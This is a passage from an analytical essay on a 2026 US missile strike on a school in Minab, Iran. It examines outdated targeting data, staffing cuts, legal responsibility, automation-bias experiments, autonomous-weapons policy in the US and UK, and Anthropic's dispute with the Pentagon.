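Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir has a commercial interest in denying fault, and the officials may have their own reasons to blame software or budget cuts. According to another unnamed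 person, Palantir added functions after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some. If this is right, the staff in February were probably relying on a check that Maven didn't yet perform.

This also helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting accounts. In March, Orenstein wrote that officials thought it unlikely that AI had caused the error. In September, officials blamed an overreliance on AI. People may have trusted the list more because it had come through Maven, even though the mistaken naval facility label didn't originate there. Orenstein suggested this when he wrote that such a system could give an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence".

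### The people who might have looked

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent civilian harm. Before an attack, they map what is around a target, estimate who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told the *Los Angeles Times* that he had cut the combined staff of several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Kumar cites a ProPublica investigation that also reported a 90 percent cut.

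Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials said this was partly because of the cuts and partly because of a separate decision to leave the teams out of planning. Their review wasn't mandatory, but it had become routine. The officials also said it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

A rough calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that checking a recent satellite image takes ten minutes per target. A thousand targets then need about 167 hours of work. Ten people working eight hours a day would finish in just over two days, while one person would need about 21 working days. A team of the old size could have fitted the check into even a fairly hurried schedule. (Some targets would take much longer than ten minutes, and others, such as an airfield with fighter jets on it, would take seconds.)

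### How much of it was speed?

The old label mattered most, since without it nobody would have put the school on the list. It could have led to the same disaster even if the staff had worked more slowly. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without a targeting system like Maven, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. Spending more time on a target list doesn't prevent such mistakes unless the staff use that time to check the labels.

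Speed mattered because it removed opportunities to catch the mistake. The team in Kabul watched a car for hours and still misread ordinary behaviour. Extra time would probably have been more useful at Minab, because a football pitch painted on the ground is much harder to misinterpret than a man carrying a bag. But someone would still have had to look, and even a week's delay might have changed nothing if the same staff were missing and the others had the same faith in Maven.

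No one can say how much each cause contributed, and the officials described small decisions that added up. The staffing cuts seem at least as important as the software's speed, because they removed the people most likely to ask what else was at the site. They also made the deadline more dangerous. Neither the cuts nor the deadline had anything to do with an Iranian threat that left the Americans only minutes to act.

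The UN mission reported that the US had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Other accounts describe only an old label on a building. If the US did rely on such intelligence, somebody had a recent reason to look closely at the site, which makes it harder to understand how nobody noticed the school.

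### What the law required before the launch

The United States hasn't ratified the First Additional Protocol, but it accepts the general duty to take precautions as *customary law*, which binds states because of their consistent practice, whether or not they have signed a treaty. When in doubt about whether an army is using a school, an attacker must presume that it isn't. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has included a similar presumption since 2023.

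How much checking is feasible depends partly on the time available, but Orenstein says the duty requires at least reasonably current data. The target in Minab was a fixed building, and anyone could buy recent satellite images of it. He finds it hard to reconcile using years-old information with this duty.

Rank also affects what is feasible. A junior officer with a list due tonight may only be able to open the file and request a new image. A general can order his staff to refresh every file once a year, connect two databases or postpone part of an attack. Kumar thinks any reasonable commander would require regular updates of satellite imagery so that people don't have to rely on old information when time is short. On this view, commanders must fulfil much of their duty long before the war starts. She also asks whether the school was on a *no-strike list*, the military's register of places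 it mustn't attack, and if so, why nobody consulted the list.

The best defence for Central Command is the American reading of the rule. Under the manual, soldiers must judge in good faith on the information available at the time, and mistakes and poor military judgement don't by themselves break the duty to take precautions. The targeting staff had an agency's official label for the site. That may well be enough to defend an individual officer who had no reason to doubt the label. It is a much weaker defence for the United States as a whole, because its own analyst had recorded the changes in 2019. An army shouldn't be able to treat information as unavailable because it keeps that information in a separate computer system.

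### When a mistake is an excuse

Whether an attack broke the law of war and whether somebody committed a crime are separate questions, and the second depends on what went on in a person's mind. Three versions of the same imaginary officer show the difference:

- He never asks how old the file is, although a careful officer would have. This is *negligence*.
- He sees that the newest picture is ten years old and realises that the building may now be something else. He approves it anyway, because the list is due. This is *recklessness*, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk.
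- He knows that the building is a school and wants to hit it. This is *intent*.

All three approve the same building, and the children die in each version. But the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to direct attacks *intentionally* against civilian objects. Under its Article 32, a mistake about the facts excuses a person if it means he lacked the state of mind the crime requires. An officer who honestly believes he is attacking a naval building doesn't intend to attack a school. Formally, this is true even if his belief was careless, though a judge may be more inclined to doubt that he held a very careless belief.

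Orenstein therefore thinks a prosecution under the Rome Statute would probably fail on the known facts. He believes even gross negligence isn't enough. Kumar relies instead on the case law of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which treated recklessness as sufficient in several judgments. In the *Galić* case in 2003, for example, the judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. She also quotes the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who gave the example of a person who shells a town without wanting to kill civilians but takes a high and unjustifiable risk of doing so.

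So Kumar and Orenstein could agree on every fact about the officer with the ten-year-old picture and still disagree about whether he is a war criminal. American military practice is closer to Orenstein's reading, since US officers normally understand "wilfully" to mean deliberately. In 2015, American aircraft repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military found that some of its personnel had broken the rules but didn't call the attack a war crime, because it had not been intentional.

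It would also be hard to bring a case before the International Criminal Court, because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. The court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral.

### No single person may have known enough

Even if recklessness is enough, a prosecutor still has to find someone who was reckless. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed but presumably didn't know that anyone would attack it in 2026, and the targeting staff who knew about the attack may not have known about the changes. People in the US military together had the knowledge that could have saved the school, but possibly no one person knew both facts. A criminal court can't convict someone by combining what several people knew.

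A prosecutor might do better with senior officers. Even without knowing about this building, they could have known that target databases go out of date, that the deadline left less time for checks, and that the cuts had removed people who used to make them. In July 2025, retired military leaders had publicly voiced concern about the planned cuts. Kumar describes this as a possible pattern of systematic recklessness. But as with the long target lists in Gaza, knowing only that a few of 1,000 targets may be wrong can't be enough for a crime. A court would need more specific evidence, such as that an officer heard that hundreds of files were years out of date and ordered the staff to use them unchecked.

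Command responsibility doesn't solve this problem. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders and civilian superiors are responsible only for crimes their subordinates commit, and an officer who approved the school as a target by honest mistake hasn't committed one. A civilian superior must also have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Orenstein applies this test to commanders, but the test for military commanders is easier to meet.

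The doctrine was meant for a general who ignores that his soldiers are murdering prisoners. It fits badly when each subordinate does roughly what the system requires and the system itself is flawed. A commander may still be liable for his own actions, such as recklessly approving the target, but a prosecutor then has to prove the commander's own state of mind.

Orenstein's alternative is much more modest. Article 92 of the US military's criminal code punishes *dereliction of duty*, and negligence is enough. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty to keep the data current, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that the person meant to hit a school. This seems the most realistic route to a trial, if investigators can tie the failure to a particular person. But the article covers only people in uniform, so prosecutors couldn't use it against a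 civilian analyst, a contractor or the defense secretary. It would also be easiest to use against whoever was assigned to update the file, who may have had thousands of others to update.

American military law has no separate list of war crimes either, so prosecutors would have to charge anything more serious as an ordinary offence such as murder or involuntary manslaughter. Kumar quotes a retired military lawyer, Brian Cox, who compares this to forcing a square peg through a round hole.

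### The UN finding and the American reply

In September 2026 the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in Minab. This is a lower standard than a criminal court needs for a conviction. The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on the town of Lamerd on the day of the Minab attack. It said 22 people died in the Lamerd strike, which Central Command denies carrying out.

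According to Reuters, the mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target worse than negligence. It found that the US had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. The mission therefore sides with Kumar on recklessness, but it attributes the awareness to "the US", while a court would have to attribute it to a specific person. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission can't bring criminal cases itself.

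The American government rejected the report without answering its details. A White House spokesperson, Anna Kelly, accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the council, which it accused of bias. But Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission also found that the Iranian government had committed crimes against humanity against its own people. Shalev writes that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

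The Pentagon has its own answer but hasn't published it. The officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that some of its personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first, and in July he said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The military inquiry began in March under a general from outside the chain of command. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised Congress transparency. According to Shalev, he also conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

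The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. The officials said that by late September the main report had been nearly complete for several months. When Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined the strike's legality in mid-November, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, they still had only the evidence available to outsiders. By contrast, the Pentagon had admitted its mistake in Kabul within three weeks.

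It is reasonable to be cautious about any outside verdict. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law is poorly suited to giving the public the quick legal clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians. Whether an attacker took feasible precautions depends on what people knew and could have checked, so the outcome alone can't settle it. But the United States has most of that information and is withholding a nearly finished report, so it can't reasonably complain that outsiders lack the facts.

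### What the United States owes without a guilty officer

Full reparation would include compensation for the families in Minab, and also rehabilitation for the injured. The United States owes it if American forces attacked a civilian building without taking the precautions the law requires, whether or not any officer was reckless. Every individual might escape conviction because the relevant knowledge was divided among them, but that division does not excuse the state, because the analyst and the targeting staff both worked for it.

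The state must also investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute. Kumar doubts that the Pentagon's inquiry satisfies this duty, because it is an administrative procedure that establishes facts and makes recommendations. She finds that earlier American inquiries, from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz in Syria in 2019, examined whether soldiers had followed their rules of engagement and didn't investigate the attacks as possible war crimes. The military disciplined people in only a few cases. It has also made *ex gratia* payments, which is money given to victims without admitting wrongdoing. A family might need the money badly, but they don't learn from it who was responsible or why the attack happened.

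More than 100 American experts on international law signed a statement in April that the strike had probably broken the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. A violation of the law of war is a sufficient basis for reparation even if it is not a war crime.

### Do autonomous weapons make this worse?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that autonomous weapons add no special accountability problem. Critics object that if such a weapon attacked a school by mistake, no one would go to prison. Heller replied that the same is true when human beings make the mistake. The law excuses a soldier's honest error, so in his view it is unfair to fault the machine for leaving no one to punish.

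The Minab strike supports his claim. The weapon was an ordinary cruise missile, people approved the target, and nobody may turn out to be guilty of a war crime. His claim is about criminal law, so it differs from Matthias and Sparrow's argument that nobody even deserves blame.

In her 2025 reply to Heller, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative* ("AWS" stands for autonomous weapon systems), Marta Bo objects to setting humans against machines in this way and to treating the gap for mistakes as inevitable. She would reform the law on mistakes instead. States could do this by making recklessness enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did, or by excusing a mistake only if it was reasonable. The second reform would also cover a negligent officer who never thought about the age of the file.

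Soldiers have a serious objection to the second option. They decide with poor information while someone may be shooting at them, and a judge would examine the decision years later. If every unreasonable mistake can lead to prison, officers may hesitate when delay gets people killed, or refuse the job. But a test of reasonableness can account for most of this. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and saw a missile symbol on their screen, so a court could easily find their error reasonable. It would expect more of people preparing an attack on a fixed building at a time their own government chose.

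Reform also matters more when software prepares the list, so Heller's comparison seems too quick. If honest belief is a complete excuse, an officer is legally safer when he doesn't look. If he opens the file and sees an old date, he has to worry about recklessness, which he can avoid by trusting the system's output and truthfully saying that he suspected nothing. People have always been able to avoid inconvenient knowledge, but a fast system that presents a finished list makes this easier and gives them a respectable reason. Honest but badly founded beliefs could therefore become more common even if the law treats each one as before.

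Bo's kind of reform might still not produce a conviction for Minab. A junior officer could argue, perhaps correctly, that it was reasonable to rely on the Defense Intelligence Agency. His superiors would find it harder to defend an arrangement that kept the correction in a different system from the error and left hardly anyone to compare them.

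## Experiments on human judgement with machine advice under time pressure

Some of the staff who prepared the Minab target list expected their software to warn them about old information. Cases like this suggest that people sometimes trust machines too much, but they don't show how often this happens or whether haste makes it worse, because nobody can repeat the day with more time or different software. Experimenters can do something close to that, because they know the right answer, decide when the machine's advice is wrong, and can give people less time in some rounds than in others.

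Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when it fired at the Tornado. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, which may be what happened with the Minab list. People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, when they reject machine advice they should trust.

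### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

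The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They combined each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score, and estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice in 20 percent of rounds. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with more background, then fell to 16 percent at the top of the scale. The 16 percent estimate is less certain because few participants scored near the top. Only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

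Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Before the test, participants practised on five aircraft without a time limit and got 2.65 right on average, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has no reason to keep a first answer. The advice was also right only about half the time, but participants didn't know that. The curve therefore shows who relies on a machine more clearly than it shows how much harm this does.

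### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

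In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent of these rounds and cadets in 3.9 percent. But the advice was right in about half of the rounds, which made this error impossible in them. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI.

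Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers from a selective academy, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They were better at the task too, getting 77 percent of practice answers right, compared with 52 percent for the public. The adjustment for practice scores makes it less likely that skill alone explains the result.

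The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. The adviser was wrong just as often under either description, so the cadets' greater trust in the supposedly tested one rested only on what they had been told. In an army with honest testing, that trust would be good judgement.

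The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would mean that the cadets were as prone to algorithm aversion as the public. This figure is doubtful. The public's total of 1,592 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who kept a correct first answer would then seem to count as having rejected the advice. The cadets' lower rate of automation bias doesn't have this problem. Because they were better at the task, they probably had more correct first answers that bad advice could have led them to change.

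Algorithm aversion can also kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

### Does less time mean more deference?

Many researchers expect people in a hurry to rely more on a machine. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses this expectation to check a new measure of reliance on AI. It compares programmers who have one hour for a task with others who have four, and treats a higher score in the one-hour group as a sign that the measure works. But earlier experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results, and Horowitz and Kahn's experiment can't isolate its effect. After AI advice, their participants changed answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid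 more of the aircraft and always came last.

A medical experiment better separates the effect of time pressure from that of difficulty. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, they judged half the images under a time limit.

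In about 7 percent of cases, wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the AI's number. A common measure of such movement is the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an expert correctly estimates 40 percent, the AI wrongly gives 70, and the expert settles on 55. The expert has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight on the advice is 0.5 and the error is 15 points. If a time limit raises the weight to 0.6, the final estimate becomes 58 and the error grows to 18 points. The number of errors stays the same, because in both cases the advice has made one correct estimate wrong.

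An officer must either approve or refuse a strike. If the officer needs to be 80 percent sure before approving, a slightly larger shift towards the machine's answer could turn a refusal into an approval. So even if time pressure only makes people shift their beliefs further, it could cause more wrong strikes.

The AI also improved the experts' average performance, and the time limit hurt their performance less than when they worked alone. Some of the improvement may come from practice, as the experts had already seen the task once. The result still supports the military argument for decision aids, because good advice may be better than none if an officer will have only seconds anyway. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

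Other experiments have found that time pressure reduces reliance on machine advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, describes one in which participants accepted the AI's recommendation more often when they had more time. People in a hurry probably keep their first answer because reconsidering it takes effort. If the machine's answer comes first, however, accepting it is the quickest option, so time pressure should increase reliance.

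Officers who work through a target list see the machine's proposal before they have formed a view. In the aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer first, so the results may underestimate how often officers would defer to the machine. The short reviews reported from Gaza are an extreme example, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds were probably wrong.

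### How large is the human share?

An army can say that a human made the final decision even if that human almost never disagrees with the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring how much the human adds. Their measure is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known, divided by the total uncertainty.

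Their measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, written H. It is 1 bit for an outcome that is equally likely to go either way, such as a coin toss, and 0 for an outcome that is certain. If Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is what finally happens, then

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y. The share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the outcome, and 1 if it tells us nothing about the outcome.

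Suppose software recommends a strike in half of all cases, and the officer reverses its recommendation at random in 2 percent of them. Strikes and non-strikes are still equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | Y) = −0.02 × log₂(0.02) − 0.98 × log₂(0.98) ≈ 0.141 bits

and the officer's share is about 14 percent. If the officer reverses 10 percent of recommendations, the same calculation gives about 47 percent.

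Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final choice to an operator. They assume a perfectly rational operator who wants the same results as the designers, and they measure how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets. If the machine is more than twice as good by this measure, the operator's share falls below 20 percent, and at three times as good it is close to zero. A rational operator should nearly always follow such a machine.

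The share rises when the designers and the operator want different things. A designer whose priority is not to miss targets may build a machine that raises many false alarms. An operator who worries more about civilians then has good reason to overrule the machine, even if it is far better than the operator at telling objects apart.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They are right that such a requirement guarantees very little. A possible remedy, based on their model, is to give the operator independent information. An operator who sees only the machine's picture and confidence score can add little, but one with a second camera or a recent report from the ground can catch errors that the machine can't.

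### What the share leaves out

Random reversals raise the score without adding any judgement. An officer who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 100 percent. A careful officer who studies every recommendation, finds that 1 in 100 is wrong and reverses only those has a share of about 8 percent, if the errors fall equally on both sides. A colleague who reverses the advice whenever a ten-sided die lands on 1 gets 47 percent. An officer who always does the opposite of the recommendation gets 0, because the advice still predicts the outcome perfectly.

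The result also depends on which cases we count. Suppose software screens 10,000 buildings and marks 100 as targets, and an officer rejects 5 of those. If we count only the 100 buildings on the list, the recommendation is always "target", so knowing it removes no uncertainty about the officer's decision, and the officer's share is 100 percent. If we count all 10,000, the share is about 4 percent. Douer and Meyer's example includes the objects the machine rejects, so the lower figure is closer to what they mean. But an army that wanted to exaggerate its officers' role could count only the buildings on the list.

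The model attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the human. If a faulty radio link blocked 2 percent of strikes at random, an analyst who looked only at recommendations and outcomes would attribute those blocked strikes to the officer. The model also leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge, so an officer who must approve each attack can get the same score as one who can only stop it, even when a veto would come too late.

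Even an accurate measure of an officer's causal share wouldn't settle her moral responsibility. An officer who decides on Monday to approve everything for the rest of the week contributes nothing to the individual decisions, but she is to blame for deciding not to look. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from moral and legal responsibility. Their score is an average over many cases, so it can't show who was at fault for a particular strike. It is more useful as a warning, because a share close to zero means that the officer's approval hardly ever changes what happens, and somebody should find out why.

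### Do people feel responsible when a machine advises them?

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did and how they rated their own contribution. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors in a factory. Each saw rectangles of different lengths and had to reject the defective ones, which were longer on average. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified each item. Participants lost two points for each defective item they let through and one for each good item they rejected.

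For half of the students, the two kinds of rectangle overlapped so much that a person working alone could classify only about 69 percent correctly. For the other half, a person could classify about 87 percent correctly. Every student worked with a weak machine that was about 69 percent accurate and a strong one that was about 87 percent accurate. After using each machine, they rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

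| Student | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Both groups felt they had contributed less when the machine was better, and their ratings followed the same pattern as their measured share. Their opinion of the machine influenced these ratings more than their actual contribution did. This suggests that an army could weaken its officers' sense of responsibility just by praising the software, although the experiment didn't test that.

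The weak students with the strong machine overruled it far too often. Their share was almost four times the model's recommended share, and they would have done better if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light. In this case, a larger human share made the decisions worse. People can also trust a machine too little, as these students did, apparently because they overestimated themselves.

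The ratings provide little evidence about guilt. The students judged statements about contribution, such as whether they had relied more on the machine than on their own abilities. Another statement, that a person using the system "remains responsible for the classification process", comes closer to answerability. Agreement with it averaged 5.9 when the machine was weak. When the machine was strong, agreement fell to 5.0 among the strong students and 4.3 among the weak students. People therefore seem to excuse others somewhat when a good machine advises them. However, no lives depended on how the students classified the rectangles. Each rectangle also stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, so the experiment can't show how haste affects these feelings.

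### From the laboratory to the command post

No one died as a result of these participants' decisions, so the stakes were lower than in combat. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people deliberated longer when a decision mattered more, yet tended to accept wrong AI advice more often. The increase in acceptance was only a trend, so the finding needs replicating. One possible reason for it is that people who fear making a serious mistake look for someone or something to share the responsibility.

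The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly use a system that unreliable. A machine that is nearly always right may be harder to supervise, as Hawley argued about the Patriot. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' low error rate over ten short rounds may therefore not last through months of correct advice. The cadet experiment also measured only errors of commission, so it can't show whether cadets would have noticed if the machine had failed to warn them.

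Laboratory participants usually work alone. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) points out that military decisions run along a whole chain of command, which one scheme divides into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack. People early in the chain have more time but know less about the eventual situation, while people near the end know more but may have no time to think. Most experiments test only someone near the end, without a superior demanding more targets or a colleague who might object.

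### Remedies

One proposal is to hide the machine's advice until the officer has given an answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment that compared this with showing the advice first. Under time pressure, people answered faster when they saw the advice first, with similar accuracy. Hiding the advice could still help with accountability, because a recorded first answer shows an investigator what the officer thought before seeing the advice.

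A forced delay would stop officers from approving a target before a minimum time had passed. The evidence for it is indirect and not very encouraging. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts without a time limit made smaller errors but no fewer of them. In *Raising the Stakes*, people who deliberated longer were no better at resisting bad advice, but they chose how long to think, and a compulsory pause might work differently. As with the Minab list, extra time would help only if somebody used it to check.

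Commanders could also plant false targets in the list that a careful officer should reject. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. The review of automation accuracy gives some reason to think that occasional errors keep people alert. Planted errors would also produce a record, so a commander who learned that an officer had approved 8 of 20 false targets could no longer claim to have believed that the checks were working. The army would need a reliable way to remove every planted target before anyone could fire at it.

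Lower caseloads would require more staff, but the software saves enough labour to allow for them. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system with 20 people and performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the corps doubled its team to 40, each person could spend twice as long on every target, and the team would still be about 98 percent smaller than the old cell.

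## National policies and the Geneva talks on keeping a human responsible

Doubling a targeting team would use only a small part of what the software saves, but no published American rule requires the Army to do so or sets a minimum time for looking at a target. Governments' written commitments are much more general.

### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It calls for weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). American officials have said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting. A weapon may therefore attack without anyone approving the target, if people used judgement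 when they decided how, when and where to use it. The directive does not ban weapons without a human in the loop, though people often think it does.

It relies mainly on a review by senior officials. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve it. A similar panel decides again before troops receive it. Among other things, the officials check that:

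- the weapon works as expected in realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts to it;
- it completes its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks an operator;
- trained operators can easily understand its controls and see what state it is in.

Several kinds of weapon don't need this review. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt, which would include most drones with last-mile guidance. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire at objects such as missiles rather than at people. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the separate legal review.

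The exemption for defences is sensible because time pressure is unavoidable there. The exemption for operator-selected targets is harder to justify because it applies however little the operator knew when selecting the target. Software that only proposes targets, such as Maven, doesn't need the review because the directive governs weapons.

### The revision ordered in 2026

In a June 2026 memo, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive to account for AI's growing abilities and told the military to adopt AI faster, in a way that respects the chain of command. By late September the Pentagon had not released a new version, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends updating the definitions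 instead of replacing them.

In April, the Pentagon had already approved a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg later obtained it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the doctrine, the Pentagon describes current practice as human in the loop and expects a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", so people would supervise attacks instead of approving them. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require" completely autonomous systems.

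A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter is about the future. The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. The Pentagon hasn't published the document, so outsiders know only the passages that Bloomberg reported.

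### Britain's "context-appropriate" human

British policy, set in 2022, calls for human involvement appropriate to the context whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering a looser rule. One told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", Semafor reported. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said it must be possible to remove the human from the process when necessary, according to the Greek news site In.gr. He denied that this would break the existing policy.

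Carns has a point, because the 2022 wording doesn't say that a person must choose every target. A minister could argue that in some contexts the appropriate human involvement ends before launch. Reports of a plan to drop a requirement therefore make the old policy sound stricter than it was. But under Carns's version, the human may leave the process only when necessary, so a person still has to decide when that is, preferably before an attack starts.

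The government that took office later in the year seems at least as keen on military AI. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that it has "doubled down" on its ambitions. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, worries about human control and also criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Such records matter for any rule about human judgement, because without them the ministry can't find out whether its officers judge well.

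Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, has since told Parliament that humans must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that he also wants human involvement in weapons that detect, select and attack targets. So Britain hasn't announced a change of policy, and this wording is flexible enough that it may never need to announce one.

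### Anthropic's contract and the courts

A supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out using its technology for fully autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the technology in any way it considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems, and Anthropic sued.

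Anthropic has won one case and lost another so far. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down one of two parallel designations. In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold the other, which rests on a different law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted reasonably because the company's restrictions could compromise military operations, and it rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation for its views on AI safety.

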